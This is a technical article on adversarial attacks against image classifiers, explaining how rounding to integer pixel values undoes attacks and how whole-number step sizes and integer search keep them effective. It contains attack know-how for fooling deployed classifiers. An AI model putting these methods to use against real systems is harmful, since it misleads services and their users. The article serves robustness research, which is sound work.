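# How adversarial image attacks handle integer pixel values: step sizes, rounding and lattice search

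## Stored images are integers, but attacks compute with real numbers

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a neural network assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust an image classifier is, and a real attacker could use one to mislead a website that automatically tags uploaded pictures. Most attacks search among real numbers because the search relies on calculus. An image file stores whole numbers, so the attacker has to convert the result before saving it, and the network may then classify the converted image correctly. Attacks differ in how they handle this conversion, and even more in what they can guarantee about the converted image.

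### From the file to the network

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. At the usual 8 bits per number, every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. One unit on this scale is called a grey level, even in a colour channel. Inception v3, a classifier common in the attack literature, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input has 268,203 values. An integer image has only whole-number values from 0 to 255, so a lossless format such as PNG can store it exactly.

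Many networks work poorly with raw pixel values from 0 to 255, so software first maps each stored value i to a real number, a step called normalisation. The formula varies. The documentation page *preprocess input* for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, lists three variants: scaling to the range from −1 to 1, scaling to the range from 0 to 1 and then adjusting each colour channel, and subtracting a channel mean without scaling. For the per-channel adjustment, programmers usually use the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled photographs. The PyTorch forum thread *Why rescale to [0,1] before normalizing images?* gives the usual figures, which for red are a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. These figures apply after division by 255, but multiplying both by 255 gives the same result on raw values, since (i/255 −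 0.485)/0.229 approximately equals (i − 123.7)/58.4.

| Normalisation | Range of the result | Size of one grey level |
|---|---|---|
| i/255 | 0 to 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.0078 |
| (i − mean)/std, ImageNet red channel | −2.12 to 2.25 | 0.0171 |
| i − mean | depends on the mean | 1 |

A perturbation size therefore means little without its scale. In the best-known early demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each value in an image by 0.007. They explained that this was the smallest bit of an 8-bit image (one grey level) after their network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two grey levels.

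Normalisation loses no information, because it maps each of the 256 stored values to a different number. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) point out in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that the result is still discrete, even though the computer now holds it in a floating-point format. No stored image can produce the real numbers between these normalised values.

Denormalisation converts the real numbers back to integers, so it has to round, and even a single library can do this in two ways. The function `to_pil_image`, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.functional*, multiplies by 255 and cuts off the fraction. The function `save_image`, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.utils*, multiplies by 255, rounds to the nearest whole number and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. A value of 0.395, which is 100.7 grey levels, becomes 100 with `to_pil_image`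 and 101 with `save_image`. Cutting off the fraction can damage even an unattacked image. In another forum thread, *Is there a way to improve this precision issue?*, a user normalised the value 16, reversed the formula, got a number slightly below 16 and ended up with 15.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) consider only targeted attacks and report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

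Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, and can compute how the output responds to each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the class probabilities. *Taking Care of the Discretization Problem*, a 2021 journal article by Bu, Zhao and colleagues and the main study of the subject, adds that a black-box attacker does not know the normalisation either. An attack that calls the target's own normalisation is therefore at best "gray-box".

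Researchers measure the size of the change, called the distortion, with a norm of the difference between the two images. L0 counts the entries that changed. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Some benchmarks add L1, the sum of the absolute changes. The budget ε is the largest distortion allowed.

Dividing by 255 converts L2 and L∞ distances from grey levels to the scale from 0 to 1; L0 is a count, so it needs no conversion. A common L∞ budget of 8/255 is thus 8 grey levels, or about 0.031. A budget of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so values in an integer image can change by at most 25. If an attack changes every value of an Inception v3 input by one grey level, the L∞ distortion is 1 grey level, or 0.0039, and the L2 distortion is about 518 grey levels, or 2.03. The L0 distortion is 268,203 if one counts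 values, but 89,401 if one counts pixels, as Carlini and Wagner do. Carlini and Wagner report distances on the scale from 0 to 1, while Bonnet and colleagues report L2 in grey levels. Bu and colleagues argue for measuring distances between integer images because the norms are supposed to approximate what a person sees.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether they seek the greatest error within a fixed budget or the smallest change that causes an error. The usual techniques follow this division fairly closely, though some attacks mix them.

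One family of attacks takes steps along the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each input value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε · sign(gradient) to the image in a single step. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats a smaller step. The attacker sets the maximum change in advance and then checks whether the altered image fools the network.

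The other family minimises distortion by continuous optimisation. Carlini and Wagner search for the change δ that minimises ‖δ‖ + c · ℓ(x + δ), where x is the original image, ℓ is zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target class, and c weights the second term. The optimiser can change each pixel value by any fraction of a grey level, and it tends to find solutions that only just cross into the target class.

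### Real and integer adversarial examples

Bu and colleagues put the difficulty in a form that covers every normalisation. Let D be the set of integer images and V the continuous set of real-valued inputs, for instance all those with values from 0 to 1. Normalisation is a map T from D to V. Denormalisation is a map T⁻¹ from V to D that satisfies T⁻¹(T(d)) = d for every integer image d. The network g accepts inputs from V. A deployed classifier accepts image files, so it consists of both parts:

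f = g∘T, that is, f(d) = g(T(d)).

A real adversarial example, made from a real-valued input v, is an input v′ in V with g(v′) ≠ g(v). An integer adversarial example, made from an integer image d, is an integer image d′ with f(d′) ≠ f(d). For a targeted attack with target class c the conditions become g(v′) = c and f(d′) = c. (These definitions compare the new output with the classifier's old output, whereas Bonnet and colleagues compare it with the true class. The two agree whenever the classifier had the original right.)

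An attack on g delivers v′. To use it against f, the attacker has to submit the integer image T⁻¹(v′), which the classifier then normalises again. The network receives T(T⁻¹(v′)), and despite the notation this is generally not v′. T⁻¹ undoes T, but T cannot restore the fractions that T⁻¹ has rounded away. A value of 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels; it rounds to 128 and comes back as 0.502. The discretization problem arises when such shifts, over all the values together, change the class:

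g(T(T⁻¹(v′))) ≠ g(v′).

An untargeted attack has then failed if the image is back in its original class. A targeted attack fails more easily, because it fails whenever the image ends up in any class other than the target c, even if that class is also wrong.

Whether this matters depends on what the attacker can control. The report on the NIPS 2017 adversarial attack and defence competition, which Bonnet and colleagues quote, let the adversary choose the exact floating-point values that the model receives, on the grounds that someone might upload a PNG file built to make the software read it incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that this would be an attack on the software that opens the file. They also ask why an adversary who can inject arbitrary numbers should have to keep them between 0 and 1. In their view, white-box access lets the attacker run a private copy of the network, but the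 classifier in use still takes image files. They remark that a simple check that every pixel value is one of the 256 permitted values would block most published attacks.

This seems right for any classifier that receives images through an upload form. A real-valued adversarial example still establishes a fact about the function g, which is enough for someone who studies g for its own sake, but it does not yet show that anyone can fool f.

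Three measures keep the two claims apart. Suppose an attack runs on N images, finds real adversarial examples for Nᵥ of them, and still has Nᵢ integer adversarial examples after denormalisation. Bu and colleagues define:

- success rate = Nᵥ/N
- true success rate = Nᵢ/N
- gap = (success rate − true success rate)/success rate

If an attack fools the network on 80 of 100 images before conversion and on 20 after it, the success rate is 80%, the true success rate is 20%, and the gap is 75%, because 60 of the 80 successes were lost. An attack that succeeds on only two of 100 images and keeps both successes has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not mean that an attack is strong. The true success rate also depends on the denormalisation, and Bu and colleagues used the one that came with each tool. Kurakin and colleagues had already defined a similar measure, the "destruction rate", as the share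 of adversarial images that return to their true class after a transformation. They applied it to printing and photographing an image, whereas the transformation here is rounding.

### What "valid" can mean

Papers often say that an attack produces a valid image, and the word can cover quite different promises. Carlini and Wagner use it in two senses within a few pages. They first impose 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 on every value so that the result is a valid image, and later note that in a valid image every intensity must be one of the integers from 0 to 255. It helps to separate five guarantees:

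1. Range: every value lies between 0 and 255, or between the corresponding limits after normalisation.
2. Whole numbers: every value is an integer on the stored scale.
3. Misclassification: the integer image still fools the classifier after normalisation, in the targeted or untargeted sense that the attack set out to achieve.
4. Budget: the distortion of the integer image, under the stated norm, is at most ε.
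5. Minimality: no integer image with a smaller distortion would fool the classifier.

Clipping keeps pixel values in range and rounding makes them whole numbers, but neither ensures that the image is misclassified. An untouched photograph already has whole-number values that are in range and within any budget, so having these properties doesn't mean an attack has worked. Kurakin and colleagues give a clipping formula that holds every value within both the range and the budget, but they warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong classification.

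The mathematical constraint in most attacks limits only the range of the values. Cinà and colleagues require x + δ to lie in [0, 1]ᵈ, the set of inputs whose d values are real numbers from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures robustness under four norms, imposes the same condition. An input can meet this condition even if an image file could not store any of its values.

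The budget also needs checking on the integer image, because rounding can enlarge a change. Under L∞, rounding to the nearest integer cannot break a budget that is a whole number of grey levels, but a change of 25.5 grey levels, the limit under a budget of 0.1, may round up to 26 and exceed it. Under L2, rounding can break even a whole-number budget. For example, if every value changes by 0.6 of a grey level, rounding increases each change to a full level.

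Minimality is by far the hardest to establish. Scionis and colleagues note that even in the continuous problem, a practical attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient change. The minimum for the integer problem is at least as large, because normalising an integer adversarial example always gives a real-valued one, but converting a real-valued one to integers often makes it stop working. Testing every candidate is infeasible for images of ordinary size. If each value of an Inception v3 input can stay the same or move by one grey level either way, there are up to 3 to the power of 268,203 images to test, a number with about 128,000 digits.

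## How rounding undoes an attack

Rounding to the nearest whole number moves each pixel value by at most half a grey level. This change is invisible, but it can return an adversarial image to its original class. The outcome depends on the size of the change that the attack made and on the margin, which is how far past the decision boundary the attacked image lies. Rounding erases a change of a fifth of a grey level but barely alters a change of 20 levels. Even a large change can fail, though, if the image lies only just past the boundary. Attacks that minimise distortion run both risks because they look for the smallest change that works.

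### How far rounding can move the margin

For a targeted attack, the margin m is the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. For an untargeted attack, it is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. Either way, the attack succeeds while m is positive. Let x be the attacked image in grey levels, q the error that rounding adds to it, and g the gradient of m, which gives the rise in the margin per grey level for each of the n values. For small errors,

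m(x + q) ≈ m(x) + g₁q₁ + g₂q₂ + … + gₙqₙ.

Each error lies between −½ and ½. In the worst case every error is half a level in the direction that hurts the attack, and the margin falls by

½(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ½‖g‖₁,

which is half the L1 norm of the gradient. As far as the linear approximation holds, an image with a larger margin than this survives any rounding to nearest.

Rounding errors rarely combine to produce this worst case. If they are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½, each has a variance of 1/12. The change in the margin then has mean zero and standard deviation ‖g‖₂/√12, or about 0.29 times the L2 norm of the gradient. For an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 values, the worst case is about 900 times this standard deviation if all the gradient components are equally large.

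Moving an image straight along the gradient by an L2 distance of t grey levels raises the margin by t‖g‖₂, so random rounding typically changes the margin as much as a move of 0.29 grey levels straight towards or away from the boundary. The full rounding error has an L2 length of about 150 grey levels for an Inception v3 input, but nearly all of it lies in directions that don't affect the margin. An attack that went one grey level past the boundary, measured in L2 over the whole image, would have a margin of 3.5 standard deviations and would survive rounding more than 99.9% of the time. If rounding were only random noise, then, attackers could solve the problem with a tiny margin.

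Both steps of this argument can fail. First, Bonnet and colleagues found that the linear approximation was often poor for two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and much better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. Second, rounding errors are not random when the attack's changes are small. The error on a change of 0.2 is always −0.2, so rounding removes the change entirely.

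### Four pixels

Suppose a linear classifier takes four pixel values with weights (4, 3, 2, 1), so the formula for the margin is exact. The original values are whole numbers well inside the range from 0 to 255. An attack succeeds when the weighted sum of its changes, in grey levels, reaches 4.5.

The shortest real-valued change that succeeds is (0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15), which is proportional to the weights. It scores 2.4 + 1.35 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 4.5 and has an L2 length of 0.82. Rounding to nearest turns it into (1, 0, 0, 0). The first pixel gains 0.4 of a level, which adds 1.6 to the score, but the other three lose their whole change, which subtracts 2.1. The rounded change scores 4, so the attack fails.

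The loss of 0.5 undoes the attack because the attack stopped exactly at the threshold, even though the loss is small next to the worst case of 5 (half the sum of the weights) and the typical random effect of 1.6. The rounded change is also longer than the original, with a length of 1 instead of 0.82, so rounding has made the image both more distorted and less adversarial. A real-valued change would have to score 9.5, more than twice what the attack needs, to be safe against every possible rounding error.

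### When the change is too small to survive

Bonnet and colleagues worked out how rounding affects the length of a change to a full-sized image. They start from an integer image, so rounding the attacked image is the same as rounding the change and adding it to the original (ignoring values pushed beyond 0 or 255). They treat the change as a vector U of known length ρ and random direction, and calculate its expected squared length D² after rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), an earlier paper by Furon, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, uses the same model.

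The textbook answer comes from signal processing, where engineers call it the high-resolution model. It treats the rounding error Q as noise that is independent of the change, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/12 in each value. Squaring U + Q gives three terms for each value: U², Q² and 2UQ. The last averages to zero, which leaves

E(D²) = ρ² + n/12.

On this account, rounding always increases the distortion. Bonnet and colleagues state the condition for it as ρ ≫ 1, but the change per value, ρ/√n, has to be large enough. In an Inception v3 input, a change of length ρ = 50 grey levels averages only a tenth of a level per value.

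The formula fails for changes that small because the rounding error depends on the change. If every value changes by less than half a level, the rounding error is exactly −U, so the three terms add up to ρ² + ρ² − 2ρ² = 0 and rounding restores the original image.

To cover the cases in between, Bonnet and colleagues computed how often a value ends up at least ℓ levels from its original. This happens when its change exceeds ℓ − ½ in either direction. For a random direction, the probability is the share of the sphere's surface that lies in two opposite caps:

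P(|E| ≥ ℓ) = 1 − I(c²; ½, (n − 1)/2), with c = (2ℓ − 1)/(2ρ),

where E is the rounded change in one value and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function for such areas. (If c is above 1 the caps do not exist and the probability is zero.) The expected squared distortion is n times the sum of ℓ² · P(|E| = ℓ) over all ℓ. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, it falls below the squared distortion before rounding when ρ²/n is less than 0.08. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.28 grey levels per value.

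The table gives values for this model, using the normal approximation, which is very accurate for such a large n. The last column gives the share of the change's effect on the margin that remains after rounding. It also assumes that the change is proportional to the gradient, as the shortest L2 change across a flat boundary would be.

| Root-mean-square change before rounding (grey levels) | Values that still differ from the original | Root-mean-square change after rounding | High-resolution formula | Effect on the margin that remains |
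|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.0008 | 0.31 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 0.28 | 7.7% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 100% |

At 0.1 grey levels, fewer than one value per image is likely to survive rounding. In the third row, rounding leaves the length of the change the same but removes about 40% of its effect. It deletes the changes in more than nine values out of ten and enlarges the rest to a full level, so the new change no longer points in the best direction. The 0.08 threshold therefore marks only where rounding starts to shorten the change, and an attack with a thin margin can fail well above it.

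Real attacks do not use random directions, and rounding removes less of a change of the same length when it is concentrated in a few values. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, ±ε, so all the values round together. Its squared L2 distortion after rounding is n times the square of the rounded ε, where n is the number of values. If ε is below ½, rounding erases the attack completely. If ε is between ½ and 1, rounding enlarges every change to a full grey level, which nearly doubles the L2 distortion when ε is just above ½.

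Bonnet and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. With rounding, the fast gradient sign method was close to all or nothing. Its success rate was near zero below ε = ½, while every setting from there to 1 produced the same image as ε = 1, which fooled the network for almost all photographs. Rounding can therefore strengthen a weak attack as well as erase it, though at the price of more distortion. The more refined attacks did worse. The authors had run them with many small steps to find the least distortion possible, and they report that rounding "completely spoils" them. (Their own rounding method, which picks a direction for each pixel, recovers most of the loss.)

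An attacker can often overcome rounding by making a larger change to the image. Zhang and colleagues tested an L2 version of projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever its distortion exceeds a set limit. Without rounding, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 61% of ImageNet images within an L2 distortion of 1, or about half a grey level per value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With rounding, it fooled the network on none of them within that limit. It still succeeded on every image at higher limits, but its average distortion rose from 1.11 to 1.85.

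On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with only 784 values per image, the average went from 1.70 to 1.74. The difference between the datasets fits the formula for the length of random rounding error, √(n/12), which gives 0.59 for an Inception v3 input but only 0.03 for an MNIST image. A perturbation of similar length is also spread over far fewer values in a small image, so each value changes by more. MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work on photographs.

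### Large changes with thin margins

Carlini and Wagner remark that rounding rarely affects the success rate of the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1. This step is 25.5 grey levels, so the rounding error is at most 2% of it. The method also takes the full step even when a smaller one would do, and often lands well past the decision boundary.

An attack that makes changes of similar size but stops at the boundary has no such protection. Bonnet and colleagues attacked photographs with projected gradient descent and show four chosen from the cases with the most visible distortion. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the rounded images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square 0.23 to 0.33 grey levels, and all four returned to their original class. Against the ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, the differences were 7 to 12 grey levels, which rounding alters by well under 1%. Three of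 the four still returned to their original class, and the fourth, a zebra, remained misclassified as a spiral.

Four hand-picked images are little evidence of how often rounding undoes an attack, but they do show that it can do so without erasing the attack's changes. When those changes are 7 to 12 levels, rounding error is close to the independent noise of the high-resolution model. Such noise can undo an attack only if the attack ends very near the decision boundary. This one did, because the authors had searched for the smallest budget that worked.

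On CIFAR10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, rounding cut the success rate of one setting of the Carlini and Wagner attack from 97% to 87%. That setting changed each value by about 1.7 grey levels on average. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for such losses. They write that many iterative attacks find examples just beside the border between two classes, and that rounding sometimes moves these back across it.

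### Rounding down

All of this assumes rounding to the nearest whole number. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks which convert their result at the end typically truncate it, cutting off the fraction. Programmers can do this unintentionally, because converting a real number to an 8-bit integer type truncates by default. PyTorch's `to_pil_image` truncates for this reason, while `save_image` avoids it by adding 0.5 first, as the code quoted in the forum thread *Torchvision.utils.save_image modifed the input tensor in place* shows.

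Truncation only lowers pixel values, with an error between −1 and 0 grey levels. The error has the same variance as with rounding to nearest, 1/12, but its average is −½ instead of zero. To first order, this shifts the margin by −½(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) on average. The shift reduces the margin if the sum is positive, meaning that brightening all pixels equally would help the attack. In the worst case, truncation can reduce the margin by up to the full L1 norm of the gradient, twice as much as rounding to nearest.

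Truncation erases small upward changes and enlarges small downward ones. If the original value is 100, an attacked value of 100.9 becomes 100 and the change is lost, but 99.9 becomes 99 and the change grows tenfold. In the four-pixel example, every change is upward and below one level, so truncation restores the original image and the score falls to 0. An attack with many small downward changes can become stronger. With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, nearest rounding erases every change, whereas truncation erases the upward changes and enlarges the downward ones to a full level. If the upward and downward halves contribute equally to the attack's effect, truncation increases the total effect by two thirds, although it also makes the image darker and more distorted.

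Readers can't always tell which kind of rounding produced a published figure. Bu and colleagues say in their journal article that conversion rounds each number down by default. But the appendix to an earlier version of the study lists a maximum conversion error of about 0.5 grey levels for most of the attacks whose settings they varied. Rounding to the nearest integer would give that figure, whereas rounding down would give one close to 1.

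### Why a loss of more than half needs another explanation

The share of adversarial examples that rounding spoils gives some indication of the cause. Suppose an attack leaves every image exactly on the decision boundary, and rounding adds noise that is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. Rounding would then move about half the images back across the boundary and the rest further past it. Fewer would move back if the attack left a positive margin, so symmetric noise should spoil about half the examples at most.

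Bu and colleagues found larger losses for eight of the 20 tools they tested, with a gap of 90% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. In these cases, the rounding error probably worked against the attack rather than being symmetric. Shrinkage has this effect whenever many changes are below half a level. Truncation has it if lower pixel values favour the original class, though it can also help the attack. No study discussed here has separated these causes by experiment. The argument also assumes a roughly flat boundary. If the wrong class occupies only a narrow region near the image, noise in almost any direction leads out of it, so symmetric noise could spoil well over half the examples. In targeted attacks, a third class may also take over.

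The cause of a failure can be hard to identify, as it is with DeepFool, an attack that aims just past an estimate of the boundary. When Bu and colleagues raised the setting that controls how far past it goes, the mean squared change nearly tripled, but the true success rate only rose from 23% to 24%. A thin margin and symmetric noise can't easily explain this, since the extra distance should have kept many of the images adversarial after rounding. Erasure doesn't obviously explain it either. If the reported changes are on a scale from 0 to 1, their root-mean-square values are 1.2 grey levels before the adjustment and 2 after it. Rounding wouldn't erase changes that large, unless a few heavily altered images dominate the average.

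## Attacks that never leave the integers: step sizes and direct integer search

An attack can avoid the discretization problem by starting from a stored image and changing each pixel value only by whole grey levels. The result is already an integer image, so saving it alters nothing. Several of the oldest attacks work this way at suitable settings, but a slightly different step size or a default in a software library can reintroduce fractional values.

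### Why whole steps are enough

Most attacks that step along the gradient have the form

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + sₜ),

where sₜ is the step and clip moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. For a pixel value that was originally x, the permitted values run from max(0, x − ε) to min(255, x + ε). All quantities here are in grey levels.

If an attack starts from the original integer image x, every entry of every step is a whole number, and the budget ε is a whole number, then every image it produces is an integer image within the L∞ budget. The proof is by induction. The starting image has only whole-number values. If xₜ has only whole-number values, so does xₜ + sₜ, where sₜ is the step. Clipping either leaves a value alone or replaces it with one of the two limits, which are whole because 0, 255, x and ε are. So xₜ₊₁ also has only whole-number values, and clipping ensures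 that they are within the pixel range and the budget.

The attack therefore only tests inputs that an image file can produce. Each input is v′ = T(d′) for some integer image d′. Denormalising v′ gives back d′, so g(v′) = f(d′), and an image that fools the network also fools the classifier. The success rate therefore equals the true success rate, though both could still be low because there is no guarantee that any image will fool the network.

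Many programs store pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, where one grey level is 1/255, which binary arithmetic can't represent exactly. After a few steps the values are off by a tiny fraction of a grey level. Rounding to the nearest integer removes that error, but truncation can lose a whole level. The step must also be a whole number of grey levels, whatever units the network uses. If the software normalises each colour channel by its own standard deviation, one grey level has a different size in each channel, so a single step size in the network's units can't equal exactly one level in all of them. Keeping the image on its stored scale and normalising it just before it enters the network is simpler.

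### Attacks that can meet the conditions

The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε, so it keeps pixel values at integers if ε is a whole number of grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer if every change to the input is smaller than that. Their best-known example changes each value by 1/255 of the range, which is one grey level. But for MNIST they set ε to 0.25, or 63.75 grey levels, which produces non-integer values.

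The basic iterative method repeats the step and clips after each one. Kurakin and colleagues assumed integer pixel values and changed each value by one grey level per step. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 when the limit ε is 8 levels and 20 when it is 16, so a value can reach the limit with a few steps to spare. They also introduced a targeted variant that uses the same steps but aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability. On ImageNet, where many classes are dog breeds, this avoids uninteresting errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

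However, an attack called the basic iterative method does not necessarily take whole-number steps. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) defines the method with any step size between 0 and ε.

The momentum version comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

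gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁),

where J is the network's error, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and α is the step size. The running total can take any real value, but the update uses only its sign, so momentum itself does no harm to the integers. Its purpose is to make the images fool other networks as well. In tests by Dong and colleagues, images made for Inception v3 fooled a different network, Inception v4, 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without it.

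The saliency-map attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In each round, it uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels that would do most to raise the target class at the expense of the others. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes the attack as setting those pixels to their maximum or minimum value, two at a time. Both extremes, 0 and 255, are whole numbers, so a changed value is an integer wherever it started. The same paper suggests an optional limit on how far each value may move. A pixel can then stop at x + ε instead of 255, so ε must be a whole number to keep the result an integer. A version of the attack with smaller steps also needs a whole-number step size. A step of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, for instance, is 25.5 grey levels.

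Bu and colleagues tested all three multi-step attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The basic iterative method and its momentum version succeeded on every image before and after conversion, and the saliency-map attack succeeded on 96% both times. These unchanged success rates don't prove that the steps were whole numbers, since an attack that goes well past the decision boundary can also survive rounding.

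### How fractions get in

In the tests by Bu and colleagues, the default ε for the fast gradient sign method was 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels, which is not a whole number. On 10,000 MNIST images, the attack succeeded on 98.61% before conversion to integers and 98.58% after it, a difference of three images. Changing ε to 76/255 closed the gap, as expected from the invariant, and the success rate was 98.55% both before and after conversion. After conversion, the attack fooled three fewer images than with the fractional setting, presumably because the budget was half a level smaller. With changes this large, whole steps make the reported success rate exact but don't make the attack more successful.

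Dong and colleagues divide the budget ε by the number of steps T to get the step size, α = ε/T, so T steps can't exceed the budget even without clipping. But a budget of 16 levels over 10 steps gives a step of 1.6. If no step is zero, each value ends up 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels above or below its original. Only values that moved the same way at every step, or up and down equally often, are whole numbers. The others are within 0.4 of a level of a whole number, which is small next to changes of this size. Choosing a T that divides ε, such as 8 or 16, avoids the problem and has almost no downside.

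Projected gradient descent works like the basic iterative method but often begins at a random point near the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made the method standard, used a random start for MNIST and CIFAR10. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels each, and its starting pixel values were also fractional.

Whole-number steps do not change the fractional part of a pixel value, so a value that starts at 103.37 still ends in .37 after any number of steps of size α = 2, unless it is clipped. If the original value was 100 and the budget ε is 8, three upward steps take 103.37 to 109.37, and clipping lowers it to 108. The value then stays whole, even if it moves back down. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign must reach a limit within 2ε/α steps, which is 8 steps here, but a value whose gradient keeps changing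 sign may never reach one. The finished image can therefore contain both whole and fractional values.

Bu and colleagues list projected gradient descent among the attacks whose settings cannot easily prevent the problem, because it adds random noise. That seems too pessimistic, since the library described in *Torchattacks* (2020) has a switch to turn off the random start, which it otherwise draws uniformly between −ε and ε. With the switch off and a whole-number step size and budget, the method meets all the conditions. An attacker who wants to keep the random start can change one line of code to draw a whole number between −ε and ε for each value.

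Other attacks use randomness in ways that are harder to adapt to integer pixel values. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) made the step size random, and they report better results than ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR10 and MNIST with no extra computation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) restarts from random points on a sphere around the original image, whose radius is half the size of the best change found so far. Almost all pixel values at these points are fractional, and the rest of the attack doesn't use fixed steps either.

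The APGD attack starts with a large step and shrinks it when progress slows. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which adopts the same rule, the first step is 2ε. At preset checkpoints, the attack halves the step if too few recent steps have increased the network's error, or if neither the step size nor the best result has changed since the previous checkpoint. With an ε of 8 levels, the step sizes are 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5. An attacker could keep them whole by not halving below 1, but APGD can still produce fractions because it combines three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous one.

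Under an L2 budget, Dong and colleagues replace the sign of the gradient g with g/‖g‖₂, so each value changes in proportion to its gradient. The whole step has a fixed length, but the change to each value is hardly ever a whole number. In an Inception v3 input, a step with an L2 length of 100 grey levels changes the values by a root-mean-square of 0.19 of a level. Rounding after every such step would remove most of it.

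**Non-integer starting images.** Software usually resizes photographs to the size the network requires. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which produces fractional values. If the program doesn't round the values before the attack begins, whole-number steps will preserve these fractions.

**A search back towards the original.** Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, can undo the guarantee after the attack has finished. It runs a binary search along the straight line from the original to the adversarial image to find the point where the class changes. This reduces the distortion, and Foolbox did it by default when Bu and colleagues tested it. When they turned the search on and kept the other settings as before, the gap rose from 0% to 90% for both the basic iterative method and its momentum version.

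The search creates both conditions under which rounding undoes an attack. It multiplies every change by the same fraction, so whole-number changes become fractional, and it stops close to the boundary, so the margin is thin. If the attack changed values by up to 10 levels and the boundary lies 4% of the way from the original image to the attacked one, then after the search no value differs from its original by more than 0.4 of a level, so rounding restores the original image exactly. This could explain why the loss was so far above one half, though Bu and colleagues did not test the cause. A version of the search that rounds each candidate before testing it, and keeps only those that still work, would reduce the distortion and return an integer adversarial example.

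### Rounding and the L∞ budget

An attack that leaves the integers must round its final image, which can push the image past a fractional budget but not past a whole-number one. If the original value x and the budget ε are whole numbers, then x − ε and x + ε are whole too, and rounding leaves them unchanged. Rounding also never reverses the order of two numbers, so a value between those limits stays between them. This holds for truncation, rounding up and rounding to nearest.

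The argument fails if ε is not a whole number of grey levels, because rounding then moves the limits. For example, typing 0.031 instead of 8/255 sets a budget of 7.905 grey levels. Any change above 7.5 levels rounds to 8, or 0.0314 on the scale from 0 to 1, so every value that the attack pushed to the limit ends up over budget. The excess is far too small to see, but a strict check would reject the image.

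To respect the budget, the attacker has to limit the changes to 7 levels, the most that any integer image can use.

### The step sizes researchers use

Recent papers still use fractional steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets α = ε/T, on the scale from 0 to 255, for both the iterative and the momentum method. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) aim to alter photographs so that people can't use them to train a model that produces deepfakes. They build JPEG compression into the attack because they expect social-media sites to compress the photographs, but they still use steps of 0.5/255, or half a grey level, with a budget of 8/255. Other papers use whole values without remarking on it, such as *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs* (2020), which has a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255.

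| Setting on the scale from 0 to 1 | Where it occurs | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | Fast gradient sign method, MNIST | 76.5 |
| ε = 76/255 | The same attack after the change | 76 |
| ε = 0.25 | Fast gradient sign method, MNIST | 63.75 |
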